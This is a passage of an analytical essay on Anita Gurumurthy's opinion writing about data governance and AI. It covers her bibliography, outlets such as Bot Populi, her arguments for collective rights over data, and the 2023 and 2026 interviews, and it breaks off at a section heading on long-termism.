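# Anita Gurumurthy's opinion writing on AI and data

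## What Gurumurthy has published, where and with whom

Anita Gurumurthy is an Indian researcher and campaigner who works on the politics and economics of digital technology. She co-founded IT for Change, a non-governmental organisation in Bengaluru, and is its executive director. According to her contributor profile at Internet Policy Review, she is a "scholar-practitioner" with more than twenty years in feminist work. Since the mid-2010s she has written opinion articles on data, digital platforms and artificial intelligence (AI), often with her colleague Nandini Chami. The articles treat these technologies mainly as questions of economic power and public rule-making.

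IT for Change turned 25 in July 2025. Besides doing policy research, it trains teachers in government schools and runs a field centre for rural women and girls in Mysuru district. Its income in 2025-26 was about 101 million rupees, 86 per cent of it from funders, according to IT for Change's *About the Organization*. IT for Change (2022) named the European Commission, the Ford Foundation, the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation and Omidyar Network India among its donors.

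Gurumurthy also takes part in some of the policy forums she writes about. According to IT for Change, the UN Secretary-General appointed her in May 2021 to a ten-member expert group on technology for development. In 2025 a UN commission invited her to join its new working group on data governance as a civil society representative. That year she also co-led the digital theme of the Think 20, the network of research institutes that advises the G20 governments. It therefore seems fair to read her articles on global rules as partly the work of a participant.

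### Terms

A few terms recur in nearly all the articles. *Big Tech* means the few very large companies, mostly American, that run the main digital platforms, cloud services and AI systems. Other writers use acronyms such as FAANG (Facebook, Amazon, Apple, Netflix and Google) for much the same group. The *Global South* is a political grouping of the poorer and formerly colonised countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America, whatever their latitude.

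*Personal data*, such as a name with a phone number or a patient's medical file, identifies someone. *Non-personal data* does not identify a person, and includes anonymised and aggregate records as well as data that was never about people. IT for Change's *Directors' Note* of 2019 gives two Indian examples: anonymised data on how people in Bengaluru commute, and soil data from small growers in the Nilgiri coffee estates. Privacy law mostly protects personal data and does much less to settle who may profit from the commuting patterns or the soil readings. Much of Gurumurthy's writing starts from that gap.

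### The articles

IT for Change appends a list of its publications to most of its annual reports. The lists for 2016-17, 2019-20, 2020-21, 2022-23, 2023-24 and 2024-25 contain 27 entries that can count as opinion articles by Gurumurthy. Two are versions of the same piece with the same title, so there are 26 titles. The table has the 20 most directly about data, AI, the digital economy and the rules for them.

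| Date | Title | Outlet | Co-author | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Beyond the Offline-Online Binary | GenderIT.org | none | women and digital policy |
| 2017 | Big Brother Getting Bigger? | Firstpost | none | privacy and Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system |
| 2017 | Concretising the Right to Privacy in Digital Times | openDemocracy | Chami | the Indian Supreme Court's privacy judgment |
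| 5 July 2019 | Digital Economy Deserves More | BusinessLine | none | digital economy policy |
| 19 Nov 2019 | Debating Political Ads on Social Media… | Firstpost | Bhavna Jha | political advertising |
| 6 Jan 2020 | Why the Debate on E-commerce Must Move beyond FDI Rules | Hindustan Times | Chami | e-commerce and foreign direct investment (FDI) |
| 24 Feb 2020 | Between Big Data and Big Brother | Bot Populi | none | data and surveillance |
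| 3 Mar 2020 | In a New World Order Driven by AI… | openDemocracy | none | AI and data capitalism |
| 10 Mar 2020 | How to Make AI Work for People and Planet | openDemocracy | none | AI policy |
| 19 June 2020 | Profiteering from the Pandemic | Heinrich Böll Foundation | Chami | e-commerce in India's lockdown |
| 2020 | A 3-Point Agenda for Platform Workers | Bot Populi | Chami | platform work |
| 27 May 2022 | Declaration of Digital Rights and Principles | CONCORD Europe | none | the EU's declaration on digital rights |
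| Jan 2023 | The Global Debate on Food Security Data | Bot Populi | Chami | food and farm data |
| Aug 2023 | The Digital Economy Is Broken—But It's Not Too Late | "Stanford Social Science Review" | R. Erumi | reform of the digital economy |
| Nov 2023 | Digital Intelligence: Challenges of the Times | Internet Ciudadana | Chami | AI, under the name the two authors often prefer |
| Dec 2023 | Accelerating Dig Bharat's Agenda | unclear | none | India's digital policy |
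| Apr 2024 | The Global Digital Compact We Need for People and the Planet | South Centre; Bot Populi | Chami, S. Sen and M. M. Ashraf; Ashraf alone | Global Digital Compact |
| Aug 2024 | Global Digital Compact: Back-Sliding to a Failed Free-market Playbook? | Bot Populi | Chami | Global Digital Compact |
| Oct 2024 | The Global Digital Compact Is Here | Bot Populi | Chami | Global Digital Compact |
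| May 2025 | Digital Justice, Neoliberalism and the World of Perma- and Poly-crisis | Bot Populi | none | digital justice |

In the table, *data capitalism* is Gurumurthy's name for an economy in which firms gain power by collecting data and keeping exclusive control of what they learn from it. The *Global Digital Compact* is the framework for digital cooperation that UN member states adopted in September 2024.

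The six titles outside the table cover subjects that are narrower or harder to classify. One from 2019 is about Facebook's bans on pages and groups. Three from 2020 are about online hate speech, women's part in public life, and farm supply chains under lockdown. One from 2022 is about companies' duties outside their home countries, and "The Digital Inflection Point", from April 2023, is a general piece.

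The "Stanford Social Science Review" in IT for Change's *Full List of Publications* for 2023-24 is probably the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, a magazine on non-profit work and philanthropy. The same list gives the outlet for "Accelerating Dig Bharat's Agenda" only as "ITfC", the organisation's own abbreviation, and links to its website. The article may still have appeared elsewhere first, since the list also links to copies of several newspaper articles on IT for Change's site.

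The lists do not cover 2017-18, 2018-19 or 2021-22. A selected reading list for 2021-22 includes no opinion article by Gurumurthy, but this is weak evidence that she published none, because IT for Change counted more than 40 media articles by the organisation that year. The resource list for 2025-26 is also a selection, and none of its four media articles is hers. A bibliography drawn from these lists therefore gives only the minimum number of articles she published.

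Some items in the lists are not opinion articles. Under "Media Articles" for 2022-23, IT for Change's *Full List of Publications* (2023) includes a charter of feminist demands for the Global Digital Compact, by Gurumurthy and Chami, which is a policy document and is not counted among the 27. The same list includes an August 2022 podcast appearance on the gender digital divide, for a federation of women's cooperatives. Gurumurthy has also written a larger body of research papers. In 2019 alone, she and Chami wrote one on AI governance for the Indian office of the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, and she and Deepti Bharthur wrote another on AI in Indian agriculture. In February 2020 she gave a keynote at a conference on AI, ethics and society in New York, and the two openDemocracy articles on AI followed within weeks.

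### Who wrote what

Of the 27 entries, Gurumurthy wrote nine alone, nine with Chami (one with two further colleagues) and nine with other co-authors. Chami was already deputy director in IT for Change's *Team 2020-21* and still held that post in 2025-26. Most of the other co-authors whose posts the staff lists record were research associates or assistants. Bhavna Jha, a research associate, shares three bylines with Gurumurthy.

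The articles Gurumurthy wrote alone help distinguish her views from those of IT for Change. They include both openDemocracy pieces on AI from March 2020. All five articles in IT for Change's *Publications* for 2020-21, by contrast, have at least one co-author. Readers can't tell from a byline who contributed which argument, and the arguments in an article with two names on it belong to both people.

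Two colleagues are easy to confuse with her. Parminder Jeet Singh, who was executive director alongside Gurumurthy in 2020-21, wrote several of the organisation's best-placed articles on AI and digital trade:

- "A Plan for Indian Self-Sufficiency in an AI-Driven World", in the business daily Mint in 2020;
- "An 'Atmanirbhar' AI Will Benefit India" (the word means self-reliant), in Hindustan Times in April 2023;
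- "This Strategic-economic Bloc Will Only Tighten the Leash", in The Hindu in May 2023.

These overlap with her subjects, and a search for IT for Change's views on AI will easily turn them up, but they are Singh's.

Anita Gurumurthy can also be confused with Gurumurthy Kasinathan, a director who leads the work on education. Some lists give Kasinathan's name as "Kasinathan, G." and others as "Gurumurthy, K.", which differs from "Gurumurthy, A." only in the initial. For example, "Mother Tongue First", published in the Deccan Herald in November 2023, is by Kasinathan.

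The six lists include no opinion article by Gurumurthy in The Hindu, Mint, Scroll or the *Economic and Political Weekly*, four of the best-known Indian outlets for serious comment. Singh, Kasinathan and other staff wrote the pieces listed from those outlets. The *Weekly* did publish a research article by Gurumurthy in 2021, written with Khawla Zainab and Sadhana Sanjay, on Indian women who do small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform. The lists are the organisation's own and could be incomplete, so she may have written an opinion article for one of the four.

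### From Indian newspapers to Bot Populi

The places where she published changed around 2020. The counts below cover all 27 entries, grouped by the annual list each appears in.

| Annual list | Indian newspapers and news sites | Bot Populi | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016-17 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2019-20 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 2020-21 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2022-23 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2023-24 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2024-25 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

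The earliest of these pieces, from IT for Change, appeared on the Indian news site Firstpost, the British site openDemocracy and GenderIT.org, a site on gender and the internet. The Indian press carried the most in 2019-20, when IT for Change's *Publications* lists two articles in Firstpost or its technology section Tech2, one in Hindustan Times, and one in BusinessLine, the financial daily of the group that owns The Hindu. BusinessLine and Firstpost each carried one more in 2020. No later pieces are listed under the Indian press, though "Accelerating Dig Bharat's Agenda" may belong there.

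The outlets that replaced Indian newspapers are mostly organisations with a position of their own. CONCORD is a confederation of European development charities, and the South Centre is a Geneva-based intergovernmental body of developing countries. Among the twelve entries since 2022, the Stanford magazine is the clearest case of a general publication with no evident stake in the argument. None of the four articles from 2023-24 appeared in Bot Populi, so Gurumurthy first moved away from Indian newspapers and only by 2024-25 moved to one main outlet.

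The reason for this can only be guessed at. The simplest explanation is the subject matter. Four of the five entries in IT for Change's *Full List of Publications* for 2024-25 are about the Global Digital Compact, a UN negotiation that interests diplomats and campaigners more than subscribers to an Indian daily. A division of labour may also have played a part. The organisation still had access to the Indian press. Singh's two articles appeared there in 2023, and in August of that year Chami and a colleague wrote about India's data protection law in the Deccan Herald. By 2024-25, however, the organisation's pieces in The Hindu and the Deccan Herald were about schools and girls' clubs.

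Bot Populi, an online magazine, is IT for Change's own project. The organisation set it up in June 2019 with six partners, including the Just Net Coalition, a civil society network it had co-founded, and launched it at the RightsCon digital rights conference in Tunis. The magazine was meant to bring perspectives from the Global South into debates on technology and social justice. IT for Change calls it "our magazine" in its annual reports and "our alternative media platform" in its *Thematic Highlights*. Plans for 2020-21 relied on the organisation's project grants to produce essays for the magazine.

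Bot Populi's audience was small, at least in the years for which figures exist. By March 2020 the site had published 37 contributions and had 5,011 unique visitors. The organisation put readership at 15,500 for 2021-22, but did not define it in a way that allows comparison with the earlier figure. A national daily such as Hindustan Times reaches far more people, and they have not already chosen to read about digital justice. A higher share of Bot Populi's readers probably draft submissions to the UN, and they may be the audience that matters for an article on the Compact.

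The magazine published more than fifty of the some sixty media articles in the 2024-25 list, many of them by contributors from outside IT for Change in Latin America, Africa and Europe. But when one of the organisation's executive directors writes there, her own institution is in effect the publisher. Although the article may be carefully edited, no editor independent of her has decided that it is worth printing or had the chance to ask for evidence or an answer to the other side.

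## Data: from privacy to who owns its value

Gurumurthy built up her argument about data over several articles between 2017 and 2023, and none of them contains all of it. Put together, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Social life produces data. People generate it by talking, travelling, trading and working, mostly with one another.
2. Its value comes from aggregation. One record is worth little, while the patterns in millions of records can be worth a great deal.
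3. Whoever holds the aggregate, and keeps it from others, can dominate a market.
4. Individual consent and privacy law do not reach that power.
5. The public therefore needs collective rights over data.

She came to the fourth premise first, while writing about the state.

### Aadhaar and the privacy judgment

Aadhaar gives each Indian resident a number tied to fingerprints and iris scans. Gurumurthy wrote about it in a Firstpost article of April 2017, which Krishnaswamy (2017), a blogger opposed to the system, reposted in *Big brother getting bigger*. Once the same number appears in many databases, she wrote, officials can combine tax, phone, pension and ration records that a person handed over separately into a profile. She accepted that this might improve the delivery of welfare, but objected that India had no data protection law, so nobody had to answer for misuse, and that someone who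 depends on rations has no real choice about enrolling.

Her most concrete example is a "cleansing drive" in which the rural development ministry cancelled 8.7 million job cards without first giving the holders a hearing. The cards entitle rural households to paid public work. The example supports her point about unchecked power, though we can't tell from the number alone how many cards belonged to real workers and how many were duplicates.

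Near the end of the article she calls privacy "a collective good that cannot be divided". She argues that free speech and political association depend on it, so everyone loses when some people lose it. This is where she first moves from individual to collective claims in these articles. The argument is in some tension with her later collective claims, because a collective interest in privacy is a reason to stop officials and companies from collecting or linking data, while a collective right to the value of data assumes that someone keeps collecting it.

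In August 2017 the Supreme Court ruled that the constitution protects privacy as part of the right to life and liberty (Inforrm, 2017). Gurumurthy and Chami welcomed the ruling in *Concretising the right to privacy in digital times* but called it only a beginning. They thought the design of a system largely determines how much privacy people have. For instance, the state could have given ration recipients smart cards that let them keep their own data, instead of checking fingerprints against a central database. They considered rules based on giving notice already obsolete, because devices now exchange data with no person involved.

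The same article, which the Latin American news agency ALAI reprinted as *A technological reading of the recent Indian Supreme Court judgment*, illustrates why consent is weak with a case in which it nearly worked as a waiver of privacy. Petitioners had challenged WhatsApp's decision to share the data of its 160 million Indian users with Facebook. The judges at first doubted that people who had agreed to the terms of a free service could plead privacy at all, though they later took the case.

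In 2017, Gurumurthy and Chami were still proposing privacy remedies: separate design rules for each class of technology, and a test of whether an intrusion is proportionate. They wanted messaging apps to use end-to-end encryption and gave Telegram as the model, a poor choice because Telegram encrypts only its optional "secret chats" that way. They did not yet ask who should profit from the data. In February 2020, Gurumurthy published "Between Big Data and Big Brother" in Bot Populi, pairing the corporate threat with the state threat in the title. IT for Change's directors also paired them in their annual note that year, describing corporate power that had "multiplied infinitely" and states with a "panoptic instinct".

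### From surveillance to market power

The economic argument is already well developed in *Why the debate on e-commerce must move beyond FDI rules*, which Gurumurthy and Chami wrote for Hindustan Times. IT for Change's publication list dates it to 6 January 2020, but January 2019 is more likely, because Gurumurthy and Chami treat a government press note of 26 December as the latest news, and Gupta, Nalam and Singal (2019), in *E-com FDI policy*, date that note to 2018.

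India allowed foreign-owned companies to run online marketplaces but not to sell their own stock on them. The press note restated the rule and barred deep discounts and favours to particular sellers. Gurumurthy and Chami argued that this would mainly help large Indian retailers such as Reliance, and that it did not address the marketplaces' main source of power, their data. A marketplace that treats every seller alike still collects data on all searches, prices and sales, and can use it to predict demand and steer customers. They wanted some of the "digital intelligence" drawn from this data to become a public utility that small shops and cooperatives could also use. They also suggested a state-run marketplace with preference for women and rural artisans, modelled on e-NAM, the government's online market for farm produce.

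Gurumurthy was less confident about that model in *Digital Economy Deserves More*, her BusinessLine article of July 2019 on the national budget. She called e-NAM "an uneasy solution at best", because many markets lacked internet connections and equipment for checking quality. Her main criticism was of a government plan to open public datasets to private companies with little accompanying public investment. Nearly half of rural India had no internet access, and open data is most useful to those who already have engineers and computers. She wrote little about ownership in the article, but she added to the case for collective rights by showing that opening data to everyone does not distribute its value to everyone.

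Gurumurthy and Chami come closest to the full argument in *Data governance and the new frontiers of resistance*, an essay for the left-wing magazine ROAR. They describe data taken from social interaction as a factor of production, comparable to land. A platform records what its users do and its algorithms learn to match them better, which brings in more activity and so more data. Eventually the company goes from "dominating the market" to "becoming the market". Their example is Amazon, which sees what sells on its marketplace and then undercuts independent sellers with its own version. Their demands include economic rights over data and the treatment of critical platforms as public utilities.

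Some of the essay's figures are unreliable. It gives Amazon's ratio of profit to sales in 2015 as 23 per cent, citing UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Amazon's accounts show an operating profit of about 2 per cent of sales that year, so the higher figure must rest on a very different definition. The essay also describes a "$60 billion ballot initiative" by Uber and Lyft over California's labour law, a figure hundreds of times what the companies spent.

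The Amazon example is better evidence, and regulators took the same concern seriously. But it also weakens the claim in the Hindustan Times article that competition law cannot deal with data power. In 2022, during a competition investigation, Amazon promised the European Commission that it would stop using sellers' non-public data in its own retail business, without anyone having to decide who owned the data.

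Coyle (2020), in *Economics in the Digital Economy*, agrees that pooled data is useful, for traffic and medical research among other things, and that one or two large firms tend to dominate digital markets. Coyle attributes much of this dominance to network effects, where a service becomes more valuable as more people use it. For a search engine, this is close to Gurumurthy's account, since each query helps to improve the results. In a marketplace, however, a rival that received all of Amazon's data would still lack its shoppers and sellers, so collective rights over data would do less to restore competition there than the ROAR essay implies.

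Erumi and Gurumurthy applied the argument to workers in *The Digital Economy Is Broken*, published in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* in August 2023. They drew on a study by IT for Change that involved conversations with more than 80 people, including trade unionists, scholars and company representatives. Employers and platforms collect data on workers' movements and keystrokes, and software uses it to set schedules or dismiss people, often with no explanation or appeal. The article recommends new data rights for workers and "worker data trusts", which would hold data on workers' behalf, but it does not explain how a trust would operate. The Ford Foundation funded both the study and the series in which the article appeared.

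### Community data and the proposal of 2020

The newspaper articles do not define the collective right, but *Data and the Digital Economy*, a chapter of IT for Change's annual report for 2018-19, does. It defines *community data* as aggregate personal data, stripped of identities, from a community that shares a place or an interest, along with data on the natural phenomena and objects associated with that community. IT for Change wanted the law to treat such data as common property.

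The chapter also explains why paying individuals for their data would not work. Since the value comes from combining many people's data, each person's share would be trivial, and payment would leave the company in control. For a taxi platform, the organisation thought the useful question was how to make the company use what it learns to benefit its drivers.

According to the same chapter, IT for Change got the concept into a draft Indian e-commerce policy and the report of the Srikrishna Committee, which worked on the country's data protection bill. The committee recommended a separate law on community data.

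In July 2020 a government committee chaired by Kris Gopalakrishnan, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, published a draft framework for non-personal data. Gurumurthy's colleague Parminder Jeet Singh was a member. Under the draft, communities would have rights in data about them, and a trustee would exercise those rights, for example by requesting data from companies. The trustee could be part of the government, and the committee suggested that the health ministry might act for the community on diabetes data.

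### A test case: farm data

Suppose a company gives the coffee growers in one district a free app. The growers enter planting dates, fertiliser purchases and yields, and sensors add soil readings. A buyer can predict the size of the harvest from ten thousand growers' yields but learns almost nothing from one grower's, so the first two premises hold easily.

The third holds with a qualification. The company can offer seed, credit and a price for the crop while knowing more than anyone it deals with. IT for Change's directors warned in 2020 of this sort of control over both what farmers buy and what they sell. But anyone who pays for satellite images can also estimate planted area and yields. The company's exclusive advantage is probably its records of loans and purchases.

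Consent fails here because a grower who refuses to use the app hardly changes the forecast, since the neighbours' fields have much the same soil and weather. This seems to be the best case for the fourth premise, because the grower is completely free to refuse and refusing still makes little difference.

The problems start with the collective right, because IT for Change's definition allows a community to be defined by either place or shared interest. A community defined by place includes everyone in the district, including shopkeepers and farm labourers, while one defined by shared interest might be all coffee growers, including large estates that compete with the small ones. Someone must then act for the community, and the candidates want different things. An agriculture department may want to check subsidy claims, while a cooperative led by the larger landowners may want a better price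 for its leading members.

Tenants could end up worse off. If a tenant improves the soil over several years, the landowner, as a member of the community with access to the data, can use the soil readings to justify a higher rent. If membership follows the land records, a tenant with an unwritten lease has no say in how the readings are used. Labourers could lose out too, because employers can use a good harvest forecast to work out how many pickers they will need and when, which may help them hold wages down. A worker data trust of the kind Erumi and Gurumurthy recommend would suit labourers better than a growers' body, but two trusts would then have claims on the same records, with no obvious way to decide between them.

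Limits on use might avoid some of this. In 2024 Gurumurthy, Chami and Rudraksh Lakra wrote a policy brief on AgriStack, the Indian government's system of linked databases on farmers, land and crops. They called for binding rules on sharing farm data, both personal and non-personal. A rule against using shared soil data to set rents would protect the tenant regardless of who counted as the community.

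### Ownership, the state and Indian business

Economists usually object to data ownership because data, unlike land, can serve many users at once without running out. The World Economic Forum's *Economists risk extinction unless they embrace digital transformation* (2019) gives the example of a street sensor that records someone walking past, and concludes that the standard framework of private property "offers no help" in deciding whose data that is. IT for Change can partly answer this objection, because it uses "data ownership" only as a loose name for economic rights and objects that companies already exclude everyone else. A right of access would give others a copy of the data while the company keeps its own. But IT for Change also wanted to restrict the flow of community data abroad, which is a right to exclude and is harder to justify because data does not run out.

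Collective rights could also strengthen the state, and much of this objection comes from Gurumurthy's own article on Aadhaar. If a ministry acts as trustee, the state she feared in 2017 gains a new reason to ask for data. The Reporters' Collective (2020) described a planned national registry and quoted privacy experts' warnings that officials could use opaque algorithms to sort people into citizens and non-citizens. IT for Change's definition offers some protection because it covers only data stripped of identities, but it is doubtful how much, since combining datasets can reveal identities again. In a January 2020 article for The Wire, A. Mittal, a colleague at IT for Change, raised the dangers of processing anonymised data without restriction.

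Indian companies might be the main winners. Gurumurthy and Chami recognised this risk in the foreign investment rules, yet their organisation was working with Indian business at about the same time. By its own account in *Data and the Digital Economy*, it led a group on keeping data in India for the Confederation of Indian Industry and helped a second business federation develop its data positions. Some on the left criticise this kind of alliance. An essay from the Transnational Institute, a research group that also published work by Gurumurthy and Chami, faults European politicians for wanting their own technology giants and describes milder reforms of digital capitalism as nationalist and still committed to private profit. The best reply is in the Hindustan Times article, which proposes treating shared data as a public utility for the benefit of small sellers and cooperatives. Without such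 conditions, a rule that moves data from Amazon to Reliance would do little for a shopkeeper.

Limits on data flows also have drawbacks. Pradeep Mehta heads CUTS International, a consumer and trade policy organisation, and belonged to the government think tank on e-commerce policy. In *Don’t strangle Indian e-commerce*, he argued that the police could get the data they needed without such limits, and that existing competition and consumer law could deal with abuses by platforms. IT for Change, which described itself as the only civil society member of the think tank set up for the draft policy, disagreed, arguing that ownership means little once data can leave the country freely. That is a reasonable point about enforcement, but a duty to keep a copy in India might address it with less burden than a ban on transfers, especially for small Indian companies that rent foreign cloud servers.

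Business groups made the sharpest attack on the 2020 proposal. The US-India Business Council, whose members include large American technology companies, opposed any compulsory sharing of proprietary data and compared it to confiscating investors' assets. The comparison depends on the company owning the data, which Gurumurthy disputes. It is stronger for data that a company spent money to clean and organise than for raw records of what its users did.

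The committee made some concessions in its revised report of December 2020. The report concentrated on datasets for the public good and made no recommendation on sharing between companies for business purposes, the issue closest to Gurumurthy's concern with market power. A year later, a joint parliamentary committee recommended putting non-personal data under the pending data protection bill. The government withdrew that bill in August 2022, and the Act that Parliament passed in its place in 2023 covers only digital personal data.

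## What the articles say about AI, before and after ChatGPT

Gurumurthy's argument about AI follows from her argument about data. If society produces the data that companies use to build AI, then society has a claim on the AI too. She had published most of this argument by March 2020, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Three articles show her earlier position, one from 2018 with Deepti Bharthur and two from 2020 that she wrote alone. The best evidence for her later position is two interviews that she and Chami gave together, in 2023 and 2026.

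Comparing articles with interviews has a weakness, because interviewers choose the subjects. A theme that first appears in 2023 may be one nobody had asked her about before.

### Three articles from 2018 and 2020

The earliest of the three articles is OpenGlobalRights' *What “datafication” means for the right to development*. IT for Change's *Assessing the AI Moment from a Global South Perspective* summarises it under the title "Artificial Intelligence: The Good, Bad and Ugly" and gives the "datafication" title to an interview with another researcher, so the organisation seems to have mixed up its entries.

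Gurumurthy and Bharthur start from the UN declaration on the right to development, which promises people a part in development and a fair share of its benefits. They thought data-driven development was delivering neither. In Brazil, for example, Netflix paid nothing towards the levies that support local film and television, and no outsider could examine how it chose programmes to recommend.

Their main AI example is more favourable. Stanford's Immigration Policy Lab had used past settlement records from the United States and Switzerland to predict where refugees would do well. Gurumurthy and Bharthur welcomed this, but asked what would happen if governments used the same software to decide whom to help at all. They therefore wanted institutions to keep auditing such systems and a "binding global code of ethics" to rule out uses of AI that break international law.

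By 2020 Gurumurthy had less hope for ethics. She explained why in her first openDemocracy article, which Bot Populi republished. Her reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Work on AI ethics mostly concerns bias in the design of an algorithm and gaps in its training data.
2. It treats the harm as a wrong to individuals, such as a defendant whose risk score is too high.
3. But AI also changes the market around it, and it can do so without treating anyone unfairly by its own rules.
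4. Correcting the algorithm therefore leaves much of the harm in place.

Her evidence for the third step comes from IT for Change's research on travel platforms. Small hotels could join a platform and accept deep discounts, or stay out and risk isolation. In the Himalayas, hike operators who had run their own businesses became contractors for the platform. Even an unbiased ranking would not restore their independence. Gurumurthy accepted that audits and transparency might curb predatory pricing. But she quoted an Indian saying, "Nothing grows under a banyan tree", and thought the largest platforms would keep their lead because they held so much data.

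The hotel example is convincing, but it is mainly an argument about competition. Gurumurthy mentions that regulators in the United States, Europe, South Africa and India were already investigating platforms' power over markets. Ethics codes may be the wrong place to look for a remedy, which is a milder complaint than saying the whole debate on AI ethics avoids the issue.

The same article extends the argument to countries. Gurumurthy cites UNCTAD's estimate that the United States and China had 90 per cent of the market value of the world's 70 largest digital platforms. She thought labelling images for foreign companies would do little to improve a poor country's position, and that new trade deals made things worse by denying governments access to algorithms and source code.

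She turned to remedies a week later, in the article that became Bot Populi's *An alternate AI framework for people and the planet*, which gives four criteria for judging AI. "Sustainable datafication" means limits on data collection and on the consumption it encourages. "Economic democracy" means room for small businesses, for instance by ranking women's cooperatives higher on shopping sites. "Multiple value imaginaries" means that AI projects could serve the public without making a profit, and that workers' cooperatives could own the robots that replace their members' labour. "Nested sovereignty" means rights over data for groups at several levels, from people with a rare disease to a city or a nation.

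Most of the criteria are questions, and Gurumurthy does not explain what should happen when they conflict. For example, a patients' group might want to keep its records from a health ministry that claims them for the nation, and nested sovereignty gives both a right to the records.

### What the interviews added

The journalist Sally Burch interviewed Gurumurthy and Chami for the October 2023 issue of Internet Ciudadana, and the news agency Pressenza republished the interview. It is probably the item that IT for Change lists as "Digital Intelligence: Challenges of the Times", which would make that entry an interview, not an opinion article. Saumya Kalia conducted the second interview, *We Need To Remove The Halo Around AI*, for the Indian site BehanBox. Kalia emailed the questions before and after the AI summit India hosted in February 2026.

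Gurumurthy's core argument did not change. In 2020 she described data as "produced socially, but owned privately". In 2023 she and Chami preferred "digital intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" because the usual term hides the social knowledge and human work behind the technology. In 2026 they called AI an innovation built on "the collective resource of social data" and said that a few companies must not monopolise it. They also still expected unequal gains, and in 2023 they feared that workers in the Global South would end up like the indigo farmers of Britain's industrial revolution, who supplied raw material for other people's industry.

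Several themes that look new in the interviews have earlier versions:

| Theme | Articles of 2018 and 2020 | Interviews of 2023 and 2026 | How new is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge commons | "digital knowledge heritage", genetic data, an "intelligence commons" | companies train generative AI on writing and art and give nothing back | old idea, new charge |
| Rights over culture and knowledge | Brazilian television; First Nations' data on their natural resources | "epistemic rights"; Warli art; the Māori language | wider, with a new name |
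| Data work | a sentence on image labelling; data rights for workers | content workers in Kenya; labour throughout the AI supply chain | more emphasis |
| Environment | packaging waste from food delivery | water and energy for training; people displaced by data centres | new examples |
| AI agents | none | limits on their use in public services | new |

Gurumurthy was also researching data work before ChatGPT, and her 2021 paper was about Indian women working through Mechanical Turk. Data work became more central to her argument in the interviews. In 2023, she and Chami cited the Kenyan workers who read violent and hateful material for the outsourcing company Sama so that language models and moderation tools could learn to recognise it.

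They wrote that the greatest threat from AI's current direction was to the environment. They compared the water used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with the amount needed to fill a nuclear reactor's cooling tower, which makes it sound like more than it is. The usual estimate is that about 700,000 litres evaporated at the data centres, roughly a quarter of an Olympic swimming pool. The total water used for all AI is a more serious concern than the amount used to train one old model.

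The point about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, is new. When Kalia asked what people were missing by worrying mainly about facial recognition, Gurumurthy and Chami answered that attackers could exploit agents in banking and welfare and hold whole public systems "under siege". They wanted red lines for deployment but did not propose any in the interview. One such rule could let an agent prepare a decision to cut off someone's rations but require an official to approve it. India's rural development ministry cancelled 8.7 million job cards without using AI agents. An agent with access to the same database might cancel as many overnight, because of an attack or a mistake.

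### Training data as a taking from the commons

Gurumurthy wrote in 2020 that global finance was "dismantling the knowledge commons". In 2023 she and Chami argued more specifically that generative AI threatens to absorb public knowledge with no duty to share or return anything. By 2026 they were calling the origin of training data "plunder". They complained that the debate had shrunk to the wording of copyright law and its fair use exceptions, and called for a binding international framework to govern training data as a commons.

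"Plunder" means something slightly different for a novel than for land or gold, because copying a novel does not use it up. It could mean that authors lose income when a model's output replaces their work, or that the public ends up paying for something made from its own knowledge. Gurumurthy and Chami gave an example of the second in 2023, in which drug companies use public health records to build proprietary forecasts that the government has to rent in an epidemic. This seems to be their strongest case, since the public pays twice. A government could prevent it fairly easily by making free access to the results a condition of access to the records.

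Their remedy for books and art was collective licensing. They supported a proposal by the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, for a body that would negotiate fees with AI companies and pay the authors who register. This fits a commons poorly, because the payments would go to individuals with registered works, while the forest communities behind Warli painting share a tradition that no one person created or owns. Gurumurthy and Chami saw this difficulty and suggested a trustee-like arrangement for cultural heritage, but gave few details. The fees may also be tiny once millions of authors share them, which is why IT for Change itself rejected paying individuals for their data.

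Gurumurthy and Chami's 2023 statement that developing countries must find ways to "harness their data resources" is also open to an objection from the left. The AI Now Institute (2026), an American research group, published an argument by the journalist Karen Hao that describing poorer countries as "data rich" repeats a colonial pattern, in which they hand over resources and rich countries get richer. Hao objects to offering data in exchange for a say in decisions. Gurumurthy would probably agree, since in 2020 she criticised "AI partnerships" that gave multinationals easy access to public data. Still, a ministry that starts to think of its citizens' data as a national resource could decide to sell it, and nothing proposed in the interview would prevent that.

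### Biased products and badly paid work

In 2026 Gurumurthy and Chami said that policy should stop focusing only on bias in AI products and look at "the mode of production itself", by which they meant the human and environmental costs along the supply chain. They expected this shift in focus to help counter caste and gender bias too.

Suppose an Indian bank uses a language model to screen loan applications. Auditors submit thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the surname. One name is common among Dalits, the people at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, and the other among upper castes. They find no difference in the results. But contractors labelled the training examples for less than the minimum wage, and got nothing whenever the client rejected their work.

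The audit provides no evidence of how the company treated these contractors. IT for Change's November 2025 policy brief on data workers, as summarised in its overview of its AI work, lists low and unpaid wages, surveillance, automated evaluation and arbitrary dismissal. A regulator could test loan decisions for years without finding any of these problems, so Gurumurthy and Chami are right that product tests miss a serious wrong.

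Their further claim, that looking at production helps against bias, is less convincing here. If the company doubled the contractors' pay and they produced the same labels, the model would make the same decisions. A company could also pay excellent wages and still train its model on decades of decisions by prejudiced loan officers. Someone would have to test the product to find out whether it treats a Dalit applicant fairly.

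Working conditions could affect bias. Workers paid by the task hurry, and a contractor who is afraid of losing work may not tell the client that the instructions overlook a caste slur. Dalit women may also do most of the labelling while upper-caste engineers earn the high salaries, in which case caste would shape how a model is produced even if the model passes every test. These mechanisms are plausible, but establishing them would require data on who does the work and how errors arise, and Gurumurthy and Chami cited none in the interview.

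The word "only" matters in their statement. Elsewhere in the same interview, they asked for continuous checks on AI products after release, because some harms appear only in use. They seem to want both kinds of scrutiny. A bank could require a caste audit and a minimum standard for data work, and refuse a model that failed either.

### Long-termism and existential risk

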